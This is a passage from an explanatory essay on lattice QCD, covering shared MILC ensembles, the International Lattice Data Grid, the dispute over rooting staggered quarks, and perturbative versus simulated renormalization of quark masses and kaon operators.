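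One of the more inventive uses of MILC's ensembles was the "mixed action", in which a group computes its propagators with domain-wall quarks on top of MILC's staggered sea. Generating ensembles with domain-wall sea quarks takes a lot of computing time, and the mixed action gave groups much of the benefit of those quarks with the computing time they had. But the two kinds of quark have different grid errors, so theorists had to extend the effective theory of mesons to describe the mismatch before anyone could extrapolate properly.

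According to the MILC review, many calculations left out some of the available ensembles, particularly the fine ones, and some did not use all the configurations in an ensemble. Analysis of the newest lattices had barely started. So for a number of these quantities, a shortage of configurations was not what limited progress in 2009. It is less clear what did, because fine lattices also need more solver time, and the review doesn't distinguish a lack of machine hours for propagators from a lack of people to do the analysis.

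MILC repeated the approach with HISQ quarks, adding charm quarks to the sea. Bazavov, Bernard and colleagues (2012) describe the new set in *Lattice QCD ensembles with four flavors of highly improved staggered quarks*. HPQCD used ensembles from this set in its 2013 calculation of $f_B$, and Fermilab/MILC added finer lattices to the set in its 2017 calculation of $f_B$.

### The International Lattice Data Grid

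Groups first shared files through a simple website, the Gauge Connection, which the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California set up in 1997. *Sharing lattices throughout the world* (2007) calls it effective but not ideal for broad international use. UKQCD proposed an International Lattice Data Grid (ILDG) in 2002, and work began that December, according to *Status of International Lattice Data Grid* (2004).

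The grid is a federation of five regional grids, in Australia, Japan, continental Europe, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each region runs its own storage and two catalogues. The metadata catalogue describes every ensemble in a standard format, including the action and the algorithm, so that a physicist can search for all domain-wall ensembles below a certain lattice spacing, for example. The file catalogue lists where copies of each configuration are stored. *Status Report on ILDG activities* (2006) counts more than 70,000 configurations with sea quarks, and *Making use of the International Lattice Data Grid* (Yoshie, 2008) reports about a year of stable operation.

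The service degraded over the following decade for lack of resources, according to Sagar, von Hippel and colleagues (2025) in *International Lattice Data Grid 2.0*. It revived only when a German program for research data paid for a professional software developer, among other things. Volunteers restarted the working groups, replaced the login system, rewrote the catalogues and extended the formats to cover newer actions.

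The recovery has been slow. *The International Lattice Data Grid (ILDG 2.0)* (2024) aimed to have new configurations from at least five collaborations by that summer's lattice conference. In February 2025, Sagar and colleagues' next steps still included starting large-scale uploads, restoring services in some regions, and repairing the descriptions of old ensembles. In July 2026, Aarts, Bali and colleagues, in *Future Requirements of Lattice Field Theory Calculations on European High-Performance Computing Facilities*, still described the project as an effort to revitalize the grid, with plans to include other types of data.

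This looks like a fairly clear case of labor shortage. Generating configurations takes a major fraction of the computer time used in lattice simulations, and according to Aarts and colleagues, configurations can remain valuable for more than a decade. Keeping them easy to find required a few programmers and some storage, which cost little by comparison, but nobody paid for this for years. The damage was probably limited because groups could still get files directly from one another, but this favors people who already know whom to ask.

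### Embargoes and credit

A group that spends years generating ensembles wants to publish from them before anyone else does. Many collaborations therefore ask for an embargo, a period during which only their own members can read the files. ILDG supports embargoes and encourages groups to upload their ensembles before the embargo ends. *The International Lattice Data Grid* (2022) explains that making an uploaded ensemble public only requires changing one access setting.

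*Reproducibility and Open Science in Lattice Quantum Field Theory* (2025) compares embargoes on lattice ensembles with those in astronomy, where observers may keep telescope data to themselves for up to 12 to 18 months. A lattice ensemble grows over a longer period, and the first few hundred configurations may be too few for a reliable result. The guide therefore suggests counting the embargo from the first publication. That seems fair to the people who did the work, but it gives outsiders no fixed date, and a group that is slow to publish can keep its ensembles closed indefinitely. According to the guide, there is little reason to withhold smaller files, such as correlators, after the paper that analyzes them is published.

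Credit is harder to arrange. On the 2003 paper, every contributor was an author, and the text identifies which collaboration supplied the configurations and which the heavy-quark propagators. But the names are in alphabetical order within each group, so a hiring committee could not tell from the list what a particular postdoc had done. Once ensembles are public, the people who made them may get only a citation. The new ILDG format has fields for the funder, the required acknowledgment, and a personal identifier that links a configuration to whoever generated it. This makes the work visible, though few committees are likely to count it like a paper with a physics result.

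Sharing ensembles also takes coordination. Users have to agree on file formats and accept someone else's choice of quark masses and lattice sizes, and people with a new action may have to wait until a working group adds it to the list. These are mostly irritations. A more serious risk is that a flaw in a popular set of ensembles would affect the results of everyone who uses them.

### The dispute over rooting

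For several years, some physicists believed that the MILC ensembles had such a flaw. A staggered quark field describes four copies of a quark, called tastes, instead of one. The simulation accounts for the effect of sea quarks on the gluon field through the determinant of the quark matrix, so a staggered field has about four times the effect it should. To compensate, MILC takes the fourth root of the determinant, a step called rooting.

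If the four tastes were identical, this would be perfectly correct. The determinant would be $\det(D+m)^4$, where $D+m$ is the matrix for a single quark of mass $m$, and its fourth root would be $\det(D+m)$. On a real grid, however, gluons can turn one taste into another. Bazavov and colleagues write the determinant for the staggered matrix $D_{\rm st}$ as

$$\ln\det(D_{\rm st}+m)=4\ln\det(D+m)+\ln\det\left[1+(D+m)^{-1}a\Delta\right]$$

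where $a$ is the lattice spacing and $a\Delta$ is the part that mixes tastes. The factor $(D+m)^{-1}$ connects distant points, and after rooting, a quarter of the last term remains. The rooted theory is therefore non-local, meaning that what happens at one point can depend directly on the field far away.

Both sides could agree that at nonzero lattice spacing no local theory of a single quark gives the same determinant as rooting, since several defenders of rooting had proved it. Four copies of such a quark would produce 15 pions of equal mass, but the staggered pions have different masses. The two sides disagreed about whether the problem disappears as the spacing goes to zero, as it must if the simulations are to be simulations of QCD.

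The most prominent critic was Creutz, who published the 1980 simulation and argued against rooting in a series of papers from 2006 to 2008. One objection concerned the 't Hooft vertex, an interaction among quarks that arises from twists in the gluon field. He found versions of it in the rooted theory that become infinite as the quark mass goes to zero. He also pointed out that rooting fails for negative quark masses.

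The defenders had both numerical and theoretical evidence. MILC's data showed the mass differences among the pions shrinking with the spacing at the rate that theory predicts. On the theoretical side, Yigal Shamir imagined starting from a very fine grid of spacing $a_f$ and averaging over blocks of points until the spacing was a fixed, larger $a_c$. At each step he compared the rooted theory with a companion theory that leaves out the taste-mixing part. The companion is local, so the usual rules for how such terms shrink should apply to it, and they imply

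$$\det(D_{\rm st}+m)^{1/4}=\det(D+m)\left[1+O\!\left(\frac{a_f}{a_c^2\,m}\right)\right]$$

with all matrices and masses taken on the averaged grid. As $a_f$ goes to zero the correction vanishes, and a local theory with one taste is left. The mass in the denominator means that physicists have to take the spacing to zero before the quark mass, because the opposite order can give wrong answers.

The defenders replied to Creutz that most of his objections would apply equally to a theory with four identical tastes and no grid, where rooting obviously works, so those objections must be wrong. The infinite 't Hooft vertices do exist in that theory, but only in combinations of tastes that don't correspond to anything physical. The defenders conceded his point about negative masses, because the rooted theory depends only on the size of the mass, not its sign. That rules out some theoretical studies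 but does not affect real quarks, which have positive masses.

This reply seems convincing on the specific paradoxes, although Bazavov and colleagues had a decade of work at stake and were summarizing an opponent's case. They also admit that Shamir's argument is not a rigorous proof. A direct numerical test of the argument was encouraging but had large statistical errors.

The dispute also shows how sharing ensembles can weaken a check of one calculation against another. HPQCD's NRQCD and HISQ values of $f_{B_s}$ agree, which is good evidence that each treatment of the bottom quark works. But both calculations used MILC configurations with rooted sea quarks, so they could agree even if rooting were wrong.

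Theorists also spent years on these papers and on the effective theory for staggered quarks, addressing problems that quark formulations needing more computer time would not have caused. This work was probably worthwhile, because using staggered sea quarks saved so much computer time.

### Keeping generation and analysis in one team

Other collaborations generate ensembles mainly for their own program. RBC/UKQCD, which joins groups in the United States and Britain, does this with domain-wall quarks. Generating its own ensembles lets the team use the same action for the sea quarks and the propagators, and choose lattices that suit the quantity it is studying. This differs from MILC's approach only in degree, because by 2006 both RBC and UKQCD were already storing configurations on the ILDG for their members, according to *Status Report on ILDG activities*.

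$B_K$, a number that describes how a neutral kaon turns into its antiparticle, has been calculated on both MILC and RBC/UKQCD ensembles. An early calculation on two MILC ensembles, with staggered quarks throughout, had a total error of about 22%, nearly all of it from a matching factor that theorists had calculated only to first order. In 2008 RBC/UKQCD published a value from its own ensembles whose main uncertainty, from the lattice spacing, was about 4%. This value was more precise mostly because domain-wall quarks allowed the team to determine the matching factor by simulation, so the improvement reflects the choice of quark action more than how the team organized its work.

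A year later Aubin, Jack Laiho and Ruth Van de Water put domain-wall quarks on MILC's ensembles and also reached an uncertainty of about 4%. They had two lattice spacings where RBC/UKQCD had one. Three people using public ensembles could therefore match a collaboration that had generated its own, although they relied on MILC's earlier labor and on methods that others had developed for domain-wall quarks. In the same convention, the two values differ by no more than about 2%. This agreement tests rooting better than the one for $f_{B_s}$ because RBC/UKQCD used no rooted quarks, and the comparison was possible only because RBC/UKQCD had generated separate ensembles.

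## Renormalization: HPQCD's quark masses and the replacement of hand calculation by simulation

The precision of early $B_K$ calculations depended mostly on the matching factor. Physicists have obtained such factors both by hand and by computer, so renormalization is a good place to compare human labor with computer time. The clearest example is the strange quark mass, for which HPQCD published two values about a year apart.

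### Why a quark mass needs a matching factor

Quarks never appear alone, so nobody can measure a quark's mass directly. The mass is a parameter in the equations of QCD, and lattice physicists adjust it until the computed masses of particles containing the quark match the measured ones. In *First determination of the strange and light quark masses* (2004), Aubin, Bernard and colleagues did this with the pion and the kaon, using two sets of MILC ensembles, a coarse set with a spacing of about 1/8 of a femtometre and a fine set with a spacing of about 1/11 of a femtometre.

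Physicists call the result the bare mass, and it depends on the grid. On HPQCD's 2005 grids, the bare strange-quark mass was 71.7 MeV at the coarse spacing and 69.9 MeV at the fine one. A quark emits and reabsorbs gluons, which contributes to its mass, but a grid of spacing $a$ has no gluons with momenta above about $\pi/a$. The bare mass has to make up for the missing gluons, and a finer grid leaves out fewer of them.

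The rest of particle physics mostly uses quark masses in a scheme called $\overline{\rm MS}$ ("MS-bar"), which theorists designed for calculations in continuous space. They let the number of space-time dimensions differ slightly from four, which makes otherwise infinite integrals finite, and then discard the terms that blow up as the number returns to four. The mass in this scheme also depends on an energy scale $\mu$, by convention 2 GeV for the light quarks. The matching factor $Z_m$ connects the two definitions:

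$$m^{\overline{\rm MS}}(\mu)=m_0(a)\,Z_m,\qquad Z_m=1+Z_1\,\alpha_V+Z_2\,\alpha_V^2+\dots$$

Here $m_0$ is the bare mass, and $\alpha_V$ measures the strength of the strong force by the attraction between two very heavy quarks. The coefficient $Z_1$ comes from Feynman diagrams with one closed loop and $Z_2$ from diagrams with two, so physicists speak of one-loop and two-loop matching.

Lattice QCD exists to avoid such a series, but one can be used for $Z_m$ because $Z_m$ only has to account for the gluons that the grid leaves out. Hart, von Hippel and colleagues (2009) point out in *Automated generation of lattice QCD Feynman rules* that on a grid with a spacing of 0.1 femtometres or less, these gluons have momenta above 5 GeV, where the strong force is weak enough for the series to converge quickly. In some cases, physicists have compared high-order calculations with simulations and found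 that the effects the series misses are small.

### Why the diagrams are harder on a lattice

In the continuum theory, either three or four gluons can meet at a point. On a lattice, the gluon field $A$ enters through a matrix for each link,

$$U=e^{agA}=1+agA+\tfrac12(agA)^2+\dots$$

where $g$ is the coupling, and the action contains products of these matrices around closed paths. Expanding the exponentials produces interactions among any number of gluons, and the order of the factors matters because the matrices do not commute. Some of the resulting diagrams have no counterpart in the continuum.

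The formulas are also much longer on the lattice. According to Trottier's 2003 review, *Higher-order perturbation theory for highly-improved actions*, the rule for four gluons has six terms in the continuum but takes dozens of lines for the simplest lattice action. When the earlier review *Lattice Perturbation Theory* appeared, its author knew of no published formula for five gluons. In *The Asymptotic Expansion of Lattice Loop Integrals Around the Continuum Limit*, one diagram of a gluon interacting with itself expands into several hundred terms.

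Trottier gives an upper limit on the number of terms that a path of $\ell$ links produces for $r$ gluons:

$$n_{r,\ell}=\frac{2\,\ell(\ell+1)\cdots(\ell+r-1)}{(r-1)!}$$

The improved gluon action that MILC used has paths of six links, and third-order calculations need rules for six gluons. This combination gives at most 5,544 terms, about half of which cancel.

After deriving the rules, theorists still have to evaluate the diagrams. A grid does not look the same from every direction, so many shortcuts for continuum integrals fail, and they usually integrate numerically.

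All of this work applies to only one action. A collaboration that changes how it smears the gluon links, for example, needs new rules and new matching factors. Hart and colleagues write that the calculation of these factors long lagged far behind the development of new actions, and that in many cases this restricted what physicists could predict from their simulations. They were explaining why their own software was needed, but the small number of completed calculations supports their claim. In 2003 Trottier wrote that physicists had done only a few two-loop calculations in lattice QCD.

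### The strange-quark mass in 2004 and 2005

Aubin and colleagues used one-loop matching and found a strange-quark mass of 76 MeV, with an error of 7 MeV from the unknown higher terms of the series. In *High-precision determination of the light-quark masses from realistic lattice QCD*, Mason, Trottier and colleagues calculated the two-loop term and found 87 MeV, with a corresponding error of 4 MeV. This was the first two-loop calculation of its kind for a light quark on a lattice.

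The ensembles did not change. Mason, Trottier and Horgan (2005), in *High Precision Fundamental Constants using Lattice Perturbation Theory*, a conference paper on the same work, say explicitly that they continued to use the bare masses from 2004. The new result therefore needed no additional configurations, and no additional propagators for the bare masses either. With the published inputs, one can follow the conversion step by step:

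| | Coarse grid | Fine grid |
|---|---|---|
| Bare mass (MeV) | 71.7 | 69.9 |
| First-order correction (%) | −0.7 | +5.3 |
| Second-order correction (%) | +16.6 | +16.7 |
| Converted mass (MeV) | 83.1 | 85.3 |

The published values are 84 and 86 MeV, about 1 MeV higher, and extrapolating to zero spacing gives 87.

The second-order correction is much larger than the first-order one, which is not what one expects of a converging series. The reason is that the first-order coefficient,

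$$Z_1=0.1188-\frac{2}{\pi}\ln(\mu a)$$

happens to pass through zero close to these lattice spacings. Its small size therefore gave no indication of how large the next term would be. Aubin and colleagues had allowed for an unknown term of $1.5\,\alpha_V^2$, or about 9%, which they called conservative. The actual coefficients were 1.9 on the coarse grid and 2.3 on the fine one. Mason and colleagues concede that the earlier result somewhat underestimated both the mass and the error, and put the shift at about 1.5 times the earlier perturbative error.

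A few other inputs also changed, including HPQCD's improved estimate of the coupling, which rose from 0.247 to 0.271 on the fine grid, partly because the earlier choice of energy scale was approximate. With the old coupling, the second-order correction on that grid would have been about 14% instead of 17%. So the new diagrams account for about 10 of the roughly 12 MeV by which the fine-grid result rose. The better coupling came from a separate HPQCD project that used 28 quantities at three lattice spacings, so some new simulation data entered the result indirectly.

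By the same-ensembles test, then, a shortage of configurations was not what had held the 2004 result back. The error budgets agree:

| Source of error in the strange-quark mass (MeV) | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 0 | 0 |
| Other simulation errors | 3 | 4 |
| Unknown terms in the matching | 7 | 4 |
| Electromagnetic effects | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7.6 | 5.7 |

Ten times as many configurations would not have changed the total error in 2004, because the statistical error already rounded to zero. Removing every simulation error would have reduced the total only to 7 MeV, while removing the matching error would have reduced it to 3 MeV. Aubin and colleagues also called the unknown higher-order terms the limiting factor. They expected two-loop matching to leave an error of about 2%, but it left 4 or 5%, the same size as the simulation error. From 2005 on, better theory and better simulations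 would therefore have helped about equally.

The queue test adds little here, because in 2004 the two-loop calculation and a new set of ensembles with a lighter strange quark were both in progress, and neither had to wait for the other.

### Could more simulation have replaced the two-loop calculation?

Mason and colleagues tried something close to this. The physical mass has to be the same on every grid, but the coupling differs between grids, so a wrong two-loop coefficient makes the results from different grids disagree. This let them treat the coefficient as unknown and fit it to the simulation data from their two grids, ignoring the value they already had from the diagrams.

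The fit gave 5.9 ± 1.9 for the unknown constant, compared with about 5.8 from the diagrams. It also gave a strange-quark mass of 85 ± 11 MeV, which is correct but has about twice the total error of the two-loop result.

The fit did poorly because the coupling was similar on the two grids. Its square was 0.086 on the coarse grid and 0.074 on the fine one, so a change of 1.9 in the constant moves the two masses in the same direction, by about 12 and 10 MeV, and changes the difference between them by only about 2 MeV. The fit had to detect that small change while allowing for ordinary grid errors, which also make the two masses differ. More grids with a wider range of spacings would have helped, and the team hoped to use them to estimate the three-loop term. But each finer grid takes far more computing than the last, and the coupling falls only slowly as the spacing shrinks, so running more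 simulations was a poor substitute for working out the diagrams for this quantity.

The 2004 paper has 18 authors and the 2005 paper has five, two of whom independently evaluated all the diagrams. Trottier had already described the two-loop mass calculation as well on its way in 2003, so it took at least two years. A handful of theorists achieved something that more runs on the same ensembles could not have, but they needed the bare masses that a much larger group had already produced.

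### Programs that derive the Feynman rules

HPQCD derived the rules for the two-loop calculation with computer programs, not by hand. The programs built on an algorithm for gluon actions that Martin Lüscher and Peter Weisz had published in 1986. Aubin and colleagues had calculated the one-loop factor both by hand and with automated methods, which let them check the programs before relying on them for two loops.

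Hart, Georg von Hippel, Ron Horgan and their collaborators wrote a similar pair of programs and released them for anyone to use. Hart, von Hippel and colleagues, in *Automatically generating Feynman rules for improved lattice field theories*, described the first version in 2004. In the 2009 version, the work goes as follows:

1. The user describes the action as a list of paths on the grid, each with a coefficient.
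2. HiPPy, a Python program, expands the exponential for every link and assigns gluons to the links in every allowed order. It merges identical terms and writes the rest to a file.
3. HPsrc, a set of Fortran routines, reads the file and builds the rule for whatever momenta a diagram requires.
4. The user combines the rules into diagrams and integrates them numerically, often on a parallel computer.

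Hart and colleagues give running times from a few minutes to several weeks, so even the "hand" calculation uses computer time, though usually much less than generating an ensemble does.

The programs still needed people to come up with ways to handle complicated actions. HISQ smears each gluon link, projects the result back onto a unitary matrix, and smears it again. Expanding all these steps at once produced so many terms that the program quickly ran out of memory. Hart and colleagues avoided this by treating the link after the first round of smearing as a new gluon field $B$. They expanded the outer layer of the action in powers of $B$, expanded $B$ in powers of the original field $A$, and had the program combine the two expansions for each set of momenta. NRQCD needed a different method because its action is a product of several blocks that the program has to expand separately. *Improved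 automated lattice perturbation theory in background field gauge* (2010) calls deriving and coding the rules for such actions by hand "highly impractical".

The strange-quark calculation had roughly 30 two-loop diagrams. Quentin Mason had also written a program that generated the diagrams, so most of the remaining labor was setting up and checking the integrals. For example, some integrals diverge at low momentum, and the divergences cancel only when diagrams are combined. Mason and colleagues therefore subtracted one integrand from another before integrating, and changed variables so that the numerical routine would converge.

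Their checks were extensive:

- Two authors generated and evaluated every diagram separately.
- They repeated the calculation in three gauges (equivalent ways of describing the gluon field), for two quark masses, and confirmed that the answer did not change.
- They compared the terms that grow with the logarithm of the quark mass with values known from the continuum.
- They varied the mass of the sea quarks over a wide range and verified that its effect cancelled in the final factor.

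An error in one coefficient of such a calculation changes the answer without making it look wrong, so this labor would be hard to cut. Having a second person repeat the calculation independently roughly doubles the work, but it catches mistakes that two people sharing a program would both repeat.

Other matching factors took much longer. In 2003 Trottier named two-loop results for heavy quarks as the main goal, and thought it reasonable to expect much of the work to be done within a few years. In 2005 Mason and colleagues reported that two-loop matching for $f_B$ was under way. Yet in 2012 Na and colleagues still had only the one-loop factor for NRQCD. The delay was probably due in large part to the NRQCD action, which is more complicated than the one for light quarks. Finishing the calculation also became less worthwhile once HISQ offered a way to avoid it. Automating the Feynman rules evidently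 did not make two-loop matching routine.

### Fitting the coefficients at weak coupling

A different approach is to obtain the coefficients of the series without drawing any diagrams. In an ordinary simulation, the strong force is strong because the physicist chooses a coupling that gives a realistic lattice spacing. One can instead choose a very weak coupling. The whole grid is then far smaller than a proton, all the momenta are very high, and the series describes the simulation well. Trottier describes the procedure: simulate a quantity at a range of weak couplings, and fit the results to

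$$\langle O\rangle=\sum_n c_n\,\alpha_V^n$$

If one first divides out the leading power of $\alpha_V$, the graph's intercept gives the leading coefficient, its slope gives the second, and its curvature gives the third.

Trottier and his collaborators applied this to Wilson loops, which are products of link matrices around a rectangle, in a theory without sea quarks. They later calculated the same coefficients from three-loop diagrams. These are some of their values for the third-order coefficient, with errors in the last digits in parentheses:

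| Size of loop | From simulation | From diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2 | −1.34(8) | −1.31(1) |
| 2 × 2 | −0.71(8) | −0.71(5) |
| 1 × 5 | −0.98(11) | −1.05(12) |
| 3 × 3 | −0.12(9) | 0.15(17) |

The diagrams gave a result eight times as precise as the simulation's for the smallest loop, but the simulation was nearly twice as precise for the largest, because the integrals in the diagrams become harder to evaluate numerically. Either method could therefore replace the other here. Their agreement is also a strong check, since a mistake in a diagram would not appear in the simulation.

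Trottier called this method largely under-exploited. It needs a new set of simulations for each action, but these run on code the collaboration already has. Its weakness is that each additional order has a smaller effect, which must be extracted from the same noisy curve.

Numerical stochastic perturbation theory, which a group in Parma developed, avoids the fit. It starts from a Langevin simulation, which changes the gluon field in small steps that combine a push towards lower action with random noise. The field becomes a power series in the coupling $g$, and the program sorts the equation for each step by powers of $g$:

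$$A=\sum_n g^nA_n,\qquad \frac{dA_n}{d\tau}=-\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial A}\right]_n+\delta_{n0}\,\eta$$

Here $\tau$ is the simulation's own time, $\eta$ is the noise, and $[\dots]_n$ means the part proportional to $g^n$. The symbol $\delta_{n0}$ is 1 for $n=0$ and 0 otherwise, so the noise enters only the lowest order directly. Each $A_n$ depends only on itself and on the orders below it, so the program can evolve all of them together up to a chosen order. Averaging over the run gives each coefficient of the series separately.

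The method takes more machine time because, to keep terms up to $g^n$, the program has to replace each multiplication of two fields with $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ multiplications. For third order in $\alpha$ ($g^6$), that is 28. According to Trottier, the Parma group had used the method by 2003 to obtain the third-order energy of a very heavy quark with sea quarks included.

Both methods still produce a truncated series. They save theorists from calculating a coefficient, but the terms after the last coefficient remain unknown.

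### The Rome–Southampton method

In 1995 Guido Martinelli and four colleagues proposed a way to do without the lattice series altogether, in *A general method for non-perturbative renormalization of lattice operators*. Physicists call it the Rome–Southampton method. Its idea is to define the renormalized quantity by a condition that a simulation can impose directly. An operator here is a combination of quark fields at one point, such as the axial current in the $f_B$ example. The method has these steps:

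1. Take some existing configurations and fix the gauge, because the behavior of a single quark depends on which of the equivalent descriptions of the gluon field one uses.
2. Compute propagators for quarks with a definite momentum $p$.
3. Place the operator between an incoming and an outgoing quark, average over the configurations, and divide out the propagators of the two external quarks. The remainder, $\Lambda(p)$, describes how gluons modify the operator.
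4. Choose the factor $Z_O$ so that at a chosen scale the result equals what it would be without any gluons:

$$\frac{Z_O(\mu)}{Z_q(\mu)}\,\Lambda(p)\Big|_{p^2=\mu^2}=1$$

The factor $Z_q$ does the same for the quark field. $\Lambda$ is scaled to equal 1 when there are no gluons. For a quark mass, one can use the operator $\bar qq$, which gives a mass factor of $1/Z_O$.

Physicists can impose this condition on any lattice action and also in a continuum calculation, because it doesn't refer to a grid. They therefore call the scheme "regularization-independent", or RI. It saves theorists a lot of work, since the code for the four steps is much the same for every action and nobody has to derive Feynman rules for smeared links.

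The method works only within a window of scales. If $\mu$ is close to $\pi/a$, the grid distorts the result. If $\mu$ is too low, effects from the binding of quarks contaminate it, and the later conversion to $\overline{\rm MS}$ becomes unreliable. Finer grids widen the window, so machine time can also improve the matching in this way.

The original version had a particular weakness at the lower end of the window. The incoming and outgoing quarks had the same momentum, so the operator itself carried none, and this let in low-energy effects involving pions that die away only slowly as $p$ increases. The improved version, RI/SMOM (for "symmetric momentum"), gives the quarks different momenta $p_1$ and $p_2$ with

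$$p_1^2=p_2^2=(p_1-p_2)^2=\mu^2$$

High momentum now flows through the operator as well, which suppresses these effects. The conversion of quark masses to $\overline{\rm MS}$ also has smaller corrections. The change takes little extra computing, but theorists had to recalculate the conversion factors for the new momenta.

Hart and colleagues object to determining matching factors by simulation because results at finite spacing can depend on the method, and because simulations work poorly for operators that mix, meaning that renormalizing one operator brings in others. They conclude that lattice perturbation theory is the only systematically improvable method for the full range of factors. The first objection matters little if one extrapolates to zero spacing, where the differences should vanish. The second was more serious, because mixing turns the matching factor into a matrix and makes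 every entry harder to measure. Mixing does not rule out simulation, though, since physicists now use RI schemes for the operators in kaon decay, which mix.

### The strange-quark mass with simulated matching

Physicists were using simulated matching for the strange quark well before HPQCD's two-loop result. Göckeler, Horsley and colleagues (1999), in *A Lattice Determination of Light Quark Masses*, found 105 ± 4 MeV without using a perturbative series on the lattice side, but they left out the sea quarks. Mason and colleagues later applied their own two-loop matching to MILC data without sea quarks and got about 96 MeV, 9 MeV above their result with sea quarks. Precise matching was therefore of limited use in 1999, because the missing sea quarks were the larger problem.

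In 2004 *Determination of Light and Strange Quark Masses from Full Lattice QCD* presented the first fully non-perturbative calculation with sea quarks, though only with the two lightest kinds. Mason and colleagues list several two-flavor results, including 97 ± 22 MeV from the ALPHA collaboration and 101 MeV, with an upper error of 25 MeV, from a Rome group. These groups had used non-perturbative definitions of the mass, so simulating the matching factor did not yet guarantee a better answer than calculating it by hand.

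*Lattice QCD at the physical point* (2010), which used simulation for the matching, reports light-quark masses with three kinds of sea quark, spacings down to 0.054 femtometres and lattices up to 6 femtometres across. The error on the strange-quark mass was just under 2%, compared with about 6.5% for HPQCD in 2005. Much of the improvement came from better ensembles, which also reduced the extrapolation errors. But simulating the matching removed one of HPQCD's two largest sources of error without anyone having to calculate three-loop lattice diagrams.

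The calculation also simulated how the mass changes with the energy scale (its running). This lets a team carry the result up to a high scale before using any series, so computer time can reduce the error from a missing term without anyone calculating it. On HPQCD's coarse grid, $\alpha_V$ was 0.29 at about 3.4 GeV, and it falls to 0.21 at 7.5 GeV. An uncalculated third-order term with a coefficient of 1 would contribute 2.5% at the lower scale but only 0.9% at the higher one.

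### Conversion to the standard scheme

However precisely a simulation determines an RI factor, somebody still has to convert it to $\overline{\rm MS}$. No computer can simulate a grid with slightly fewer than four dimensions, so a simulation cannot impose the $\overline{\rm MS}$ condition directly. Theorists have to calculate the same quantity in both schemes with continuum diagrams and take the ratio. Lundstrum (2026), in *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, who had AI agents carry out several such conversions, separates the two steps:

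$$Z^{\rm lat\to\overline{MS}}=Z^{\rm RI\to\overline{MS}}\;Z^{\rm lat\to RI}$$

The right-hand factor comes from a simulation and the other from diagrams. For operators that mix, both are matrices.

Quoting the answer in the RI scheme would avoid the conversion, but this only helps if everyone else uses that scheme too. A decay rate, for example, combines the lattice result with coefficients for the high-energy part of the process, which theorists usually calculate in $\overline{\rm MS}$. The scheme dependence cancels only if both parts are in the same scheme.

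The kaon mixing parameter $B_K$ is a recent example. Its operator destroys a strange quark and a down antiquark and creates their antiparticles. In 2025 Martin Gorbahn, Sebastian Jäger and Sandra Kvedaraitė published *RI-(S)MOM to $\overline{MS}$ conversion for $B_K$ at two-loop order*, which covers both the original and the symmetric momenta.

The operator contains four quark fields, so each diagram produces many different products of Dirac matrices, the matrices that describe the quarks' spin. Only some of these products contribute to the conversion factor. Lundstrum describes an approach that uses projectors to pick out the relevant products before doing any integrals. This removes the spin and direction indices and leaves scalar integrals, which are fewer and easier to evaluate. Some identities among Dirac matrices hold only in exactly four dimensions, so theorists have to choose conventions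 for the leftover terms and use the same ones throughout the calculation.

This two-loop factor appeared 30 years after the Rome–Southampton method and 17 years after RBC/UKQCD's value of $B_K$ with simulated matching. In 2008 the lattice spacing was the main source of uncertainty in $B_K$, and a better conversion factor would have changed the total uncertainty very little, so the 17-year gap does not show that the missing factor held $B_K$ back for that long.

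### How much labor the simulations replaced

Suppose the field uses $k$ lattice actions and needs matching factors for $n$ operators. Calculating them all with lattice diagrams takes about $kn$ calculations, each with complicated rules. With an RI scheme, computers calculate the part that depends on the action, and theorists calculate only about $n$ continuum conversion factors, which every collaboration can use. The continuum rules are short, and other particle physicists have already written much of the software. With ten actions, this would eliminate 90% of the diagram calculations and make the rest easier. This count is rough, because some operators need no matching and nobody ever calculated every combination by hand.

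The saving in people's time is smaller than that, because someone still has to choose the momenta, check that the window is wide enough and estimate the errors. But for a simple operator such as the quark mass, computing replaced most of the labor on the lattice side. This became possible only after five authors devised the method in 1995.

Sometimes theorists avoided both the diagrams and the simulation. The matching factor for a light quark does not depend on its mass, so it cancels in the ratio of two quark masses. As early as 2004, Aubin and colleagues found the ratio of the strange-quark mass to the average of the up and down masses to be 27.4, with an error of less than 2%, almost none of it from matching. The 2010 result was 27.53.

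HPQCD extended this idea to the charm quark in *Precise charm to strange mass ratio and light quark masses* (2009). Theorists can determine the charm mass accurately with continuum diagrams because the strong force is fairly weak at that scale. HPQCD used HISQ for both charm and strange quarks, found the ratio of their masses to 1%, and so obtained the light-quark masses to 1.5% without a lattice matching factor. The lower error came partly from newer simulations, but it also depended on using the mass ratio, an idea that required almost no computing.

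For $B_K$ and the operators in kaon decay, nobody has found a similar way around the conversion to $\overline{\rm MS}$, so more machine time can make theorists' calculations more valuable. A one-loop conversion is good enough while lattice errors are large. As more computing reduces those errors, the missing two-loop term accounts for a larger share of the total error, and at some point a few theorists could reduce the total more by calculating that term than further runs would.

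## RBC/UKQCD and kaon decay: decades of theory and analysis for one number

RBC/UKQCD, whose domain-wall ensembles gave an independent value of $B_K$, has also worked for many years on the decay of a kaon into two pions. RBC stands for RIKEN (a Japanese research institute), Brookhaven and Columbia, and UKQCD is the British lattice collaboration. *LQCD* (2015), a review of the field, calls the amplitudes for this decay a decades-long challenge.

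The decay tests CP symmetry, which exchanges particles with antiparticles and left with right. If this symmetry were exact, the long-lived neutral kaon $K_L$ would never decay into two pions. It occasionally does, mostly because it contains a small admixture of a state that is allowed to. The parameter $\varepsilon$, about 0.002, describes this indirect effect. A much smaller effect, $\varepsilon'$, comes from the decay itself, and experiments find it by comparing charged and neutral pions:

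$$\varepsilon'=\tfrac13\left(\eta_{+-}-\eta_{00}\right)$$

Each $\eta$ is the amplitude for $K_L$ to decay into that pair of pions, divided by the same amplitude for the short-lived kaon. The admixture contributes equally to both and drops out. Two experiments, NA48 at CERN and KTeV at Fermilab, found that the real part of $\varepsilon'/\varepsilon$ is 16.6 ± 2.3 in units of $10^{-4}$, the units for all the values below. An effect this small could reveal new sources of CP violation, but only if physicists know what the established theory predicts:

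$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon}=\frac{i\omega\,e^{i(\delta_2-\delta_0)}}{\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}\left[\frac{{\rm Im}A_2}{{\rm Re}A_2}-\frac{{\rm Im}A_0}{{\rm Re}A_0}\right]$$

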